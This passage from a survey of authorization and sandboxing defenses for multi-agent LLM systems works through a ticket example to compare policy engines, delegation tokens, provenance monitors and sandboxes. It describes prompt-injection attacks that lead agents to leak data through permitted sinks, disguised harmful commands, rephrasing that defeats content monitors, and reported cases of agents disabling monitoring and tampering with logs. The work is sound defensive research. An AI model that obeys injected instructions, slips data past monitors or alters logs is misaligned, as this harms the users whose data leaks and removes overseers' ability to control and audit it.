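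AgentCap's score is less opaque than that objection suggests, since anyone can recalculate it from the log, but its consequences are harder to foresee. After one anomaly, such as a request made in the wrong order, an agent needs 79 normal actions to get from 0.56 back to 0.8. The sample banking policy requires 0.8 for sending money, so the agent couldn't pay a bill until then. An attacker could also stop work on ticket 4127 by getting the coder to make several requests that the engine will refuse.

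In *AgentCap*'s test of 23 combinations of settings, the system cut off a misbehaving agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the settings, and never blocked the one legitimate request in each trial. One request per trial is too few to show how often honest agents would lose access.

Named states seem better for a short-lived associate like the coder. The coder will rarely make enough calls to recover its score, so "restrict after two refusals, quarantine after three" would have nearly the same effect and be easier to explain to the engineer. A score makes more sense for an agent that works for months. Named states still leave some uncertainty, because Sharma and Shah also list "suspicious tool patterns" as a trigger and acknowledge that detecting unusual behavior may require a classifier that makes mistakes.

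### Letting a model update the rules

Progent uses a language model to write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. If it wouldn't, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

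If the coder finds that the bug is in a single file, the model can immediately narrow the policy to that file. Adding a second repository requires someone's approval, so tricking the model into requesting it is not enough to widen the policy. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues set it to approve every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules, without any protection from a user refusing expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

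Another test of Progent used a director with six specialized associates, such as a banking agent and an email agent. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. All seven agents shared one policy, so this test doesn't show whether Progent can keep one associate from using a permission meant for another. Developers can give each agent its own policy instead.

### Should models or people write the rules?

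*AgentCap* directly compares its handwritten policies with Progent's generated ones. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the agents completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks under AgentCap and 68.0% under Progent. The generated rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted, and blocked legitimate calls with other values.

AgentCap also let fewer attacks through than Progent did. AgentCap's rate was 5.1%, so Progent's must have been higher in this comparison, although Shi and colleagues measured 1.0% for Progent. The comparison restored two attack tasks that Progent's released software leaves out, which may explain part of the difference between the two Progent results. Either way, the comparison is between rules tailored to a known benchmark and rules that a model wrote on the spot.

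Models make characteristic mistakes when they write rules. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a model to translate 372 written access rules into Rego. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results compiled, met style checks and passed tests of what they should allow and refuse. The model often left out the active rule needed to forbid something. It also dropped conditions, so that "the assigned nurse" became any nurse.

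Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy then broke the work into steps. The model first identified who may do what to which resources, and under what conditions. Software checked those parts against a list of valid terms, then tested and repaired the resulting code. This raised the success rate to 50.3%. The share of prohibitions with correct code rose from 37.5% to 87.5%, so one in eight was still wrong. Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a rule means what its author intended.

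People don't necessarily do better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, one had a model review them, and one set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

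The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Of its 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which put off the decision until the agent acted, and participants then usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically.

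These participants were ordinary users. Security engineers might write firmer rules, but they can still make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the guarantees of an earlier version of Progent depend on handwritten policies, in which people easily make mistakes. It suggests that a separate model should evaluate policy changes. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes more generally that an engine can apply a wrong rule with perfect consistency.

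Progent can combine rules written by people with rules generated by a model. People write "generic policies" that apply to every task, which Progent checks first and the model can't override. The generated rules decide any call that the generic policies neither allow nor forbid, so a company that wants to protect its production system has to forbid access to it explicitly in a generic policy.

### Separation of duties

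In accounting, the person who requests a payment shouldn't also approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies this principle to an agent that runs commands on a computer. The system has four roles:

- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate, which is a policy engine, allows it, denies it or asks a person.
- The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
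- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The agent can't write to the gate, the rules or the log. Each approval covers the exact bytes the executor will run and works only once. Jing added these two limits after tests showed that an agent could change a file after getting approval for it, or reuse an old approval.

Jing tested eight configurations on up to 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions and 122 harmful commands in disguised forms. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, which leaves 117. The main results cover six configurations:

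| Configuration | Normal tasks completed | Openly dangerous actions permitted | Disguised harmful commands permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 100% | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| Gate that accepts only structured requests | 100% | – | 22.2% (of 18) |
| All four roles | 100% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a file check before execution | 100% | 29.7% | 30.8% |
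| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 88.9% | 23.0% | 7.7% |

The sandbox accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. A sandbox limits what a command can do however the agent writes it, so it also limits the disguised commands that rules for recognizing dangerous ones will sometimes miss. The file check did not affect these figures because it addresses attacks on the approval process, such as changing an approved file. It raised the share of those attacks that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

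Jing counted "ask" as permission, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. The permitted shares would be lower in a company where a person reads the questions and refuses the harmful ones. In a comparison with three models that Jing told to require approval for dangerous actions, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59, but these counts also include some requests for confirmation. When Jing presented the same case five times, the models' answers agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

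The 88.9% completion rate in the table is corrected from 79.6%. Jing used a program to predict what the sandbox would do instead of running every case in a real one. The program predicted that the sandbox would block 11 of the 54 normal tasks. When Jing reviewed those 11, five only read files. The program had treated them as attempts to write, which the real sandbox wouldn't do. That leaves six blocked tasks and 48 completed ones. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox let the agent write to a smaller area than the gate's rules did. Developers can avoid such failures by giving the gate and the sandbox the same write boundary.

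### The sandbox re-run

Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox:

| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
| The sandbox or its approval step refused the command | 61 |
| The command took effect | 5 |
| The agent itself declined | 5 |
| The command couldn't run in the test setup | 10 |
| The command ran but had no effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |

The first two rows are the 66 cases that Jing considers a fair test of the sandbox, and 5 of 66 is 7.6%. Three of the five commands deleted files inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to work. The result of a fourth is doubtful because the agent had left temporary files there. Only one command deleted a decoy file outside the workspace. The sandbox restricted writing more completely than deleting.

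The 7.6% is close to the predicted 7.7% only by coincidence. For the same 66 commands, the program had predicted a rate of 3.0%. Across all 94, it predicted that five commands would take effect, but five others did instead.

Better evidence for the sandbox comes from Jing's comparison of 88 commands run with and without it. Removing the sandbox allowed 45 more commands to run, and every command that ran with the sandbox also ran without it. In the first attempt without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and repeated the runs with stricter exclusions.

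Jing studied one agent on one Windows computer and excluded collusion between agents. If one agent can get another to approve its requests, the separation could fail, so the director shouldn't approve actions it assigned to the coder. A shared log can also lose records when several processes write to it at once. Jing's log lost 9.7% of its records with two processes and 31.3% with eight. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

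## Which harms do permission checks stop, and which get through?

A policy engine can apply every rule correctly and still let an agent do harm with a permission it legitimately holds. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard against attacks that exceed an agent's permissions and attacks that stay within them.

### DelegateGuard's six conditions

A grant in DelegateGuard names its holder, a purpose, the operations and sinks the holder may use, the labels of the data it may move, and the remaining delegation depth. Before any action that moves data, software outside the model checks six conditions:

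1. The agent making the request is the grant's holder.
2. The action's purpose falls within the grant's purpose.
3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant includes every label on the data.
5. The grant includes the sink.
6. Nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it derives from.

If any condition fails, the software refuses the action and logs the reason. Purposes work like folder paths, so "fix-bug/reply" falls within "fix-bug". The whole check takes 1 to 2 microseconds because it only compares short lists.

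For ticket 4127, the replier's grant would cover one label (the status message) and one sink (the customer):

| The replier's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the status to the customer | allowed |
| Send the status to another address | refused by condition 5 |
| Send code from the branch to the customer | refused by condition 4, if the code carries its label |
| Send the status after the engineer cancels the task | refused by condition 6 |

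### The 45 attacked cases

The benchmark has five workflows, each with one legitimate destination for its sensitive data:

| Workflow | Sensitive data | Legitimate destination |
|---|---|---|
| Email triage | private email thread | the user |
| Scheduling | list of attendees | internal calendar |
| Contract summary | confidential clauses | the user |
| Code review | undisclosed security flaw | review comment in the code repository |
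| Customer follow-up | customer record | internal note |

An injected instruction reached the agent through a tool's output, a shared memory or a message from another agent. The instruction was to send data to an outside address, create a wider permission or act after someone had canceled the task. Testing these three channels and three kinds of attack in five workflows gave 45 cases. Each had a harmless counterpart, so a system that refused everything would score badly.

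With scripted requests, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The test's design guarantees this result for any program that correctly implements the six conditions, because every attack either went beyond what the grant allowed or relied on a revoked grant. The same is true of a run over 517,401 real emails from the energy company Enron. DelegateGuard read only labels that other software had attached, so the run shows that it can handle that many emails, but not that it can recognize a sensitive one.

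Tran-Truong and colleagues then let two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, decide what to request. Qwen proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama in 44. DelegateGuard blocked all of them, again by construction, so the useful result is how readily these two models obeyed an injected instruction. That is little evidence about today's leading models, since the study included no frontier model and its largest were open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The models also wrote their requests in a fixed format, and nothing actually left the test system.

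A longer test let agents based on Qwen2.5-7B exchange messages, learn why DelegateGuard had refused a request and revise their plan once. It covered a single worker, a director with a chain of two associates, and two workers that shared a memory. Over 90 runs, half of them attacked, the agents proposed 102 unsafe actions. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without checks and in 9 with DelegateGuard, which also let the agents complete all 45 ordinary tasks. Telling an agent why its request was refused didn't reliably stop it from trying again. In one email run, the agent tried the same outside address again, and DelegateGuard refused it a second time.

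All nine leaks came from the code review workflow, which had nine attacked runs (three arrangements times three channels). DelegateGuard therefore stopped every leak in the other four workflows and none in code review.

### Simpler defenses

In another 450 scripted runs, Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with simpler defenses:

| Defense | What it checks | Attacked runs that leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
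|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 73% | 100% |
| Allowlist | whether the sink is on the workflow's list | 20% | 100% |
| Label-flow check | whether data with this label may go to this sink | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | whether the message contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | the six conditions | 20% | 100% |

On this measure, a plain list of allowed destinations did as well as the full token system. A company that worries only about data going to unknown addresses could start with such a list and get most of the benefit.

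DelegateGuard did better than the allowlist in ten further cases, stopping all of them while the allowlist stopped none. In five, the worker tried to send an otherwise legitimate message after someone had canceled the task. In the other five, the worker used the right tool and a destination on the allowlist, but tried to send data it had no permission to move.

Tran-Truong and colleagues chose those ten cases to show what an allowlist can't express, so the 10 out of 10 result doesn't estimate how often the difference matters in practice. An operator could also stop the first five by removing the destination from the allowlist when the task ends, but this is awkward when other tasks still use that destination. A token tied to one task avoids the problem. The comparison also used a simple label-flow check, and Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a richer system, with rules about who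 owns data and when it may leave, could do better in code review.

Many real allowlists are coarser than the one in this test because they list tools instead of destinations. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool for sending money. Once the tool is on the list, the model can enter any recipient.

The output monitor has the opposite weakness. It blocked every outgoing message that contained a known marker from the secret data. Four of the five workflows legitimately send such data to the user or to an internal note, so the monitor blocked those messages too. Also checking the recipient would probably allow more tasks to be completed. But real secrets don't contain such a marker, and an agent can reword a secret, so the 0% is probably too optimistic.

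### One unneeded sink

To find out which mistakes in a root grant matter most, Tran-Truong and colleagues left the checking software unchanged and ran the 45 attacks and 45 legitimate tasks with faulty grants and labels:

| Mistake | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One unneeded external sink | 30 | 0 |
| One unneeded external sink, and labels missing | 30 | 0 |
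| Labels missing | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label, matching the grant | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label, not matching the grant | 0 | 45 |
| No permission to send | 0 | 45 |
| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |
| Extra labels | 0 | 0 |
| An extra operation | 0 | 0 |
| Extra delegation depth | 0 | 0 |

A single external address, added for convenience, let through every attack except the 15 that relied on a revoked permission. The mistakes that block legitimate work are much easier to find, because all 45 tasks fail at once and someone complains. The extra sink disrupts nothing, so it can stay in the grant until an attacker uses it. (The result for a broad purpose is odd, since a wider purpose should admit more requests, not fewer.)

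The zeros for extra labels, operations and depth apply only to these 45 attacks. An extra label would matter if the workflow let its holder send the additional data somewhere an outsider can read it.

### Proposition 1

The leaks in code review have a general cause, which Tran-Truong and colleagues state as a proposition. Suppose a monitor decides on each action from the agent, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but ignores the message's content and length. Then any secret can be sent, with the monitor's permission, through any sink that some agent is allowed to use and outsiders can read.

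The proof takes four steps:

1. Since an agent may use the sink, the monitor allows it to send some harmless message there, such as "The fix looks correct."
2. Replace the text of that message with the secret, and keep the agent, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants the same.
3. The monitor ignores the text, so its inputs haven't changed and it allows the new message too.
4. An outsider reads the sink and learns the secret.

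In ticket 4127, the reply to the customer is such a sink, because the customer may be the attacker. If the replier had a piece of private code and put it in the reply under the label "status", all six conditions would hold.

The proposition is correct, but its second step contains two assumptions that a developer can do something about.

The proof assumes that the agent has the secret. A replier that has never received any code can't send it, no matter what the monitor ignores. Separating agents into zones keeps the secret from the agent that can reach the public sink, although the director might still pass it along.

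The proof also keeps the labels the same. That is realistic if agents declare the labels themselves, as Tran-Truong and colleagues assumed when they tested attacks that stay within an agent's permissions. Elsewhere in the paper, they say trusted software attaches the labels and agents can't drop them. If that software reliably followed data through every summary, private code would keep its own label and condition 4 would stop it.

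Better labels wouldn't have solved the code-review problem, however. In that workflow, the agent is allowed to post material derived from the undisclosed flaw, so the harmless comment and the harmful one carry the same label. Finer labels could separate them only if something checked each comment's content to decide its label.

The experiments fit this account. Of 26 attacks designed to test the limits of the agents' permissions, 18 leaked data without a defense. With DelegateGuard, 3 did, all through the review comment, and the allowlist let the same three through. In a wider set of 93 attacks, 9 leaked data with DelegateGuard and 12 with the allowlist. Tran-Truong and colleagues then added three more workflows with public destinations, and 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. No leaks remained when they treated all legitimate destinations as internal, because they count data as leaked only if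 an attacker can read it. In a real company, though, someone might later copy an internal note into an email to a customer.

### Content checks and deliberate release

Tran-Truong and colleagues propose combining permission checks with two controls on content. A monitor would examine messages to public sinks, and a trusted step would decide which information may leave. They leave building the combination to future work.

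Deliberate release is the more dependable of the two when the message can be short. If the replying agent can send only "fixed", "not fixed" or "more information needed", the text of one reply can reveal at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. The agent could still convey a little through when it replies, but not a file of source code. A free-text reply of 500 characters, by comparison, has room for 31 card numbers of 16 digits each.

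Many tasks need free text, so something has to judge the content. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without a language model. It records what an agent reads and looks for copied 12-character pieces in what the agent later tries to send or write. A trusted policy then determines whether material from that source may go to that destination.

In tests, AGATE refused at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work often involves copying text from one place to another. In a test with a simulated mailbox, it refused a request whose inputs came from an untrusted file, but wrongly allowed the next request after the agent rewrote the inputs. AGATE is designed to decode text that an agent has encoded, but the results don't show whether that feature was active. A content check like this can catch careless copying, but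 an attacker can get past it by persuading the agent to rephrase the text.

### When permitted steps add up

Proposition 1 concerns a single message, but harm can also build up over several actions that each pass every check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the report's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

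They call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending the report to a forbidden address, is visible in the request itself.

Their monitor detects cumulative violations by recording where each file came from:

1. Trusted software records every tool call, including its inputs and effects. It doesn't rely on the agent's description of what it did.
2. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. The report therefore counts as derived from the invoice rows.
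3. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares this history with the user's instruction.
4. It answers "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The last answer means that part of the record is missing.

In the tests, a gate blocked both violations and unknowns. Hossain and colleagues ran two small open models through 120 attacked and 120 ordinary runs with the gate and the same number without it:

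| Model | Attacked runs with an unsafe effect, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 6 | 104 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 → 7 | 110 → 106 |

In a separate test, the full monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected only 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed the record of earlier events, and 48 when they kept that record but removed the links between files. A monitor that judges each request separately therefore misses most of these violations, even if it knows the rules well.

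The monitor needs a complete record of the agent's actions. With part of the record missing, detection fell to 51 of 80 attacks. The gate also blocked many more harmless actions because it couldn't trace where the data came from, so the agents completed only 76.7% of ordinary tasks. Attacks adapted to the monitor in advance reduced detection to 60 of 80. All these figures come from 24 attack templates that Hossain and colleagues repeated with variations, so the totals overstate the number of independent attacks.

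### Can a person see the pattern?

An approval prompt normally shows only the next step, so a careful person can approve the last step of a forbidden sequence without noticing. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests, half of them malicious, through one of four interfaces. Each interface had 20 users:

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
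|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The sentence on the combined effect may have helped further, but the estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals than with the plain log to 3.8 points more. It made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps; volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with either interface.

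Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were malicious. An engineer who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably pay less attention.

### Spending limits for ticket 4127

Some harms add up, and software can track the total. Suppose the payment bug charged the customer several times, and the company adds refunds to the root grant for ticket 4127, with limits of $50 per refund and $120 for all refunds together.

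| Refund requested | Total if allowed | With only the $50 limit | With both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | allowed | allowed |
| $40 | $90 | allowed | allowed |
| $40 | $130 | allowed | refused |
| $30 | $120 | allowed | allowed |

With only the limit per refund, an agent could make 20 refunds of $50 and pay out $1,000 without breaking a rule.

An AGATE grant can set such limits on the amount per call, the total amount and the number of uses. If the software can't read the amount in a request, the grant doesn't cover that request. Zhang and colleagues designed AGATE to count the amount toward the total when it allows the action, before the tool runs. A refund that fails afterwards still counts, which is inconvenient but safer than counting it too late.

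AGATE also keeps a list of recent effects, grouped by target. If an agent writes to the same file twice with different text, the second attempt needs a new approval. The list holds about 128 entries per session, so AGATE can miss repeats in a very long task.

### Sharing a limit among associates

The total is harder to enforce when the director divides the refunds between two associates. Each could receive a token for the full $120, and together they could pay out $240, just as the two repliers could each send one reply. Neither the subset test nor *AgentCap*'s limit on a child's budget of calls prevents this.

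The director could split the money and give each associate $60, so that neither needs to know what the other has spent. But if one customer is owed $80 and the other nothing, the first associate runs out while the second has $60 it doesn't need.

Alternatively, trusted software can keep one running total for the root grant and count every associate's refunds against it. This wastes nothing, but every refund must go through that software, which also has to check and update the total in a single step. Suppose $50 remains and both associates request $50 at the same moment. If the software checks both requests before it records either, it allows both and pays $50 too much.

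The system must track the total used under each permission, rather than under each token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes what can happen when an agent doesn't know whether an action succeeded. Suppose the payment service takes too long to respond and the associate tries the refund again with a new token. A rule that each token works only once doesn't prevent the second refund, because the second token hasn't been used. The paper proposes CapLease, which records how much of an authorization the agents have used, independently of the tokens.

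### What a limit can't choose

A limit restricts how much an agent can do, but not which permitted actions it takes. Dongol works through a case in which an injected message uses up an agent's sending budget, so the software refuses the reply the agent was supposed to send. On ticket 4127, the "send once" limit would stop a second message, but if the replier sends the attacker's message first, the customer never gets the real one.

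In a small experiment, the full *AgentCap* system completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler version that checked only the token's lifetime and budget allowed eight calls before the budget ran out. A budget limits the damage, but the system also has to check the recipient and the source of the request.

A limit on the number of actions can also allow the wrong ones. *Agenra* (2026) considers a task in which the agent may delete A and B once each. A limit of two deletions would be too loose, since the agent could delete A and then an unrelated item C. Separate grants for A and B are more exact but harder to change safely.

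Suppose someone widens the first grant to cover either A or B, and the software always uses the first grant that fits. An agent that deletes B first uses up the wider grant and can't then delete A, because the remaining grant covers only B. But it could delete B again if someone had restored it. Adding a permission has blocked a legitimate sequence (deleting B, then A) and allowed a forbidden one (deleting B twice). *Agenra* therefore checks whole sequences of actions when someone changes a policy, including ones the agents have never tried.

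### Forbidden combinations

*AgentCap* compares permissions in pairs to block forbidden combinations, such as access to private code together with a way to send data out. A policy with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The customer-service policy forbids 6 of the 28 pairs among its 8 permissions, and the banking policy forbids 9 of the 55 pairs among its 11 permissions.

Rules about pairs are easy to check but can be too strict. A leak requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, so a rule would only need to forbid combining all three. *AgentCap* turns this rule about three groups into three rules about pairs, so it also forbids combining any two. An associate that reads the ticket and answers the customer would break one of these rules even if it had no private data.

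A developer also has to decide whose permissions to count together. On ticket 4127, the coder can read private code and the replier can send a message:

- If the policy counts each associate separately, both can work, but they could still leak the code together by way of the director.
- If the policy counts the whole task together, it prevents that leak by refusing the reply. The agents can then never finish the task.

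A practical rule would count the whole task but make an exception for the fixed status message. The company would then depend on the program that produces that message, which is much smaller than a language model and easier to check.

Expired permissions should count too. If the coder's permission to read the code ends in minute 45, the code may still be in the coder's context window afterward.

### The unresolved part

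Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorizing agents and rated how well ten families of mechanisms meet each one. Only one requirement, which they call aggregation bounds, got no rating above "partial". It calls for a limit on everything the agents learn and combine during a task, not just on each tool. On this requirement, they rated information-flow control and provenance tokens (signed records of where an action came from) "partial" and the other eight families "none". The ratings cover only the literature in the review, so a solution may exist elsewhere.

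Limiting what an agent can learn is different from limiting what it can spend. Two refunds of $50 always come to $100, but two pieces of information can reveal much more together than separately. Suppose one associate may list the dates on which payments failed, and another may list which customers contacted support on each date. Neither list shows whose payment failed. But if only one customer contacted support on a day when a payment failed, a director with both lists can make a good guess that the payment was theirs.

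Databases have had this problem for decades. Someone allowed to see only totals can request the combined salary of ten employees, then of nine of them, and subtract to find the tenth person's salary. Database designers can limit such queries or add random noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues doubt that these methods would work for agents, which combine emails, calendars, code and customer records by reasoning in ordinary language. They suggest limits on queries, labels that follow data and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but present these as directions for research.

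Information-flow control can record which sources contributed to a result, but not how much the result reveals about them. That depends on what the recipient already knows and can work out, which is information a policy engine usually doesn't have. Surapani and colleagues therefore consider aggregation bounds the hardest of their seven requirements to state formally.

The invoice example has the same gap. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built can detect that a report contains individual invoice rows when the user allowed only totals. But if a supplier sent only one invoice that month, the supplier's total equals the amount in that row, so the auditor learns the private amount even though the report follows the user's instruction exactly.

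## How does an execution sandbox contain an associate?

A permission check can stop only the requests that reach an enforcement point. When the coder asks to run the tests for ticket 4127, the policy engine receives one request, to run code on branch fix-4127, and allows it. The test program can then open files, start other programs or connect to a server without making another tool call. The coder's token lists no destinations, but that doesn't stop the program from opening a connection.

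An execution sandbox limits the program itself, as Jing's did with many of the disguised commands that the policy gate had let through.

### What a sandbox has to limit

Programs act on the rest of the computer through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program needs one to open a file, for example, or to start another program. For the coder, the sandbox could set these limits:

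| What to limit | The coder's limit | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | a copy of branch fix-4127, and system libraries it can only read | the program reads another customer's data |
| System calls | the types that editing and testing need | the program exploits a flaw in a rarely used part of the kernel |
| Network | calls to the coder's own language model | the program sends out private code |
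| Credentials | no real ones inside the sandbox | the coder leaks a key |
| Processes | a maximum number, all under the same limits | the program starts a helper that has no limits |
| Time and memory | until minute 45, with 4 GB of memory | a faulty test occupies the whole computer |

Linux has built-in tools for some of this. According to *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024), seccomp filters system calls and Landlock restricts access to files and folders. Programs that the coder starts inherit both sets of limits. Some other mechanisms don't pass their limits on, so a developer has to check each one.

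Landlock doesn't restrict files that a program opened before the limits took effect, so the surrounding software has to apply those limits before it starts the coder.

### What each type of sandbox shares with the host

The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on:

| Type | Kernel that handles the program's system calls | What separates the program from the host |
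|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions, such as Landlock | the host's | rules about files and system calls |
| Container | the host's | a private view of files, processes and the network |
| User-space kernel | a substitute that runs as an ordinary program | the substitute, which passes only some requests to the host |
| Small virtual machine (micro-VM) | its own | virtualization software and the processor |

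A container starts quickly, but it shares the host's kernel and therefore that kernel's flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one computer with their default settings. The container reported the same kernel version as the host. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger would therefore apply inside the container, unless the host already had the fix.

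They also checked how many of 14 kernel functions with a history of serious flaws a program in each sandbox could reach:

| Product | Type | Functions reached |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 5 |
| E2B | micro-VM | 7 |
| microsandbox | micro-VM | 11 |
| Daytona | container | 11 |
| Arrakis | micro-VM | 12 |

The counts show that "micro-VM" describes a sandbox's design, not its level of security. They don't show that Arrakis is weaker than a container, because reaching a function doesn't mean an attack on it would work. In a micro-VM, the function may also belong to the guest's own kernel, so an attacker who exploited it would still be inside the virtual machine.

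Maintenance varied even more. Product developers took between 0 and at least 471 days to adopt fixes to the underlying software, and E2B hadn't updated the software under its self-hosted version for 399 days. The software under microsandbox has no published vulnerabilities, but nobody had systematically tested it for them, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat their absence as a lack of evidence. They give no overall ranking. They didn't try to break out of any product and considered only companies that run their own agents on their own computers.

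### One request through OpenShell

The coder's test program has no network access, but the software that runs the coder still has to send the conversation to a language model. This requires an API key, a secret that identifies the company's account. If the key were in the sandbox, an injected instruction could make the coder reveal it.

OpenShell, an open-source system from the chip company NVIDIA for running agents in sandboxes, keeps the real key outside. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how version 0.1.2 divides the work. A small program called the broker runs in the sandbox with the agent. A supervisor runs separately, for example in another container. A call to the model would go like this:

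1. The coder's software tries to connect to the model provider. Its request contains a fake key.
2. A seccomp filter intercepts the system call, and the broker forwards the request to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the company's policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor replaces the fake key with the real one and opens the connection itself.
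5. The supervisor passes the provider's answer back to the coder.

The broker lets ordinary programs work without changes. The coder might find a way around it, but a separate outer barrier blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor, so the supervisor is still hard to avoid.

As with Sweeney's delegation server, a hijacked coder has no real key to leak but can still make any request the policy allows. A badly designed service might repeat the key in its answer, though. The coder also has to send private code to the model to do its work, so the company has to trust the model provider with that code.

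According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the policy's rules can depend on which program in the sandbox is making a request. The company could therefore let the coder's own software reach the model but block the test program from doing so.

That document describes an earlier layout in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. An agent that took over the sandbox would also have taken over its supervisor. Moving the supervisor outside the sandbox removes that weakness.

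OpenShell can update network rules and credentials while an agent is running, but changes to file and process limits require a new sandbox. If the engineer cancels ticket 4127 in minute 20, the company can cut off the coder's access to the model without shutting down the sandbox. However, the supervisor keeps its last working configuration when an update fails, so a lost connection to the central server could leave the old rules in force after someone has withdrawn them.

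### Airlock's two virtual machines

If the coder's sandbox and the supervisor are containers on the same computer, they share a kernel. An agent that gained control of that kernel could rewrite the supervisor's policy, read the real keys and delete the logs.

Airlock puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. The agent's machine also holds its tools, while the supervisor's machine holds the policies, the real credentials and the logs. The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has one connection for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine.

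Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its own virtual machine. The agent can then forge requests, but the supervisor still checks every one. File access gets an additional check outside the virtual machine, because an agent that controls the kernel could switch off Landlock.

The supervisor's machine also sends its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger confirms that the connection has been recorded. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine too, the earlier records survive, except for a few seconds of file accesses and other minor events. Abdollahi and colleagues mention audits of recent incidents in which some agents disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

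They measured the cost on 12 tasks, with six runs of each. The comparison system ran all of OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine:

| Average time per task | One virtual machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Web searches and other remote tools | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Work on the computer itself | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
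| Total | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Total with the outside ledger | – | 95.0 s | +11% |

The local work became a third slower, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Tasks that move a lot of data would slow down more, because the connection between the two machines carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a connection within one machine.

These times are estimates. No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues imitated the missing features in software on a small development board. The comparison also leaves out the overhead of using confidential virtual machines. They base their security argument on the design and report no attempts to break it.

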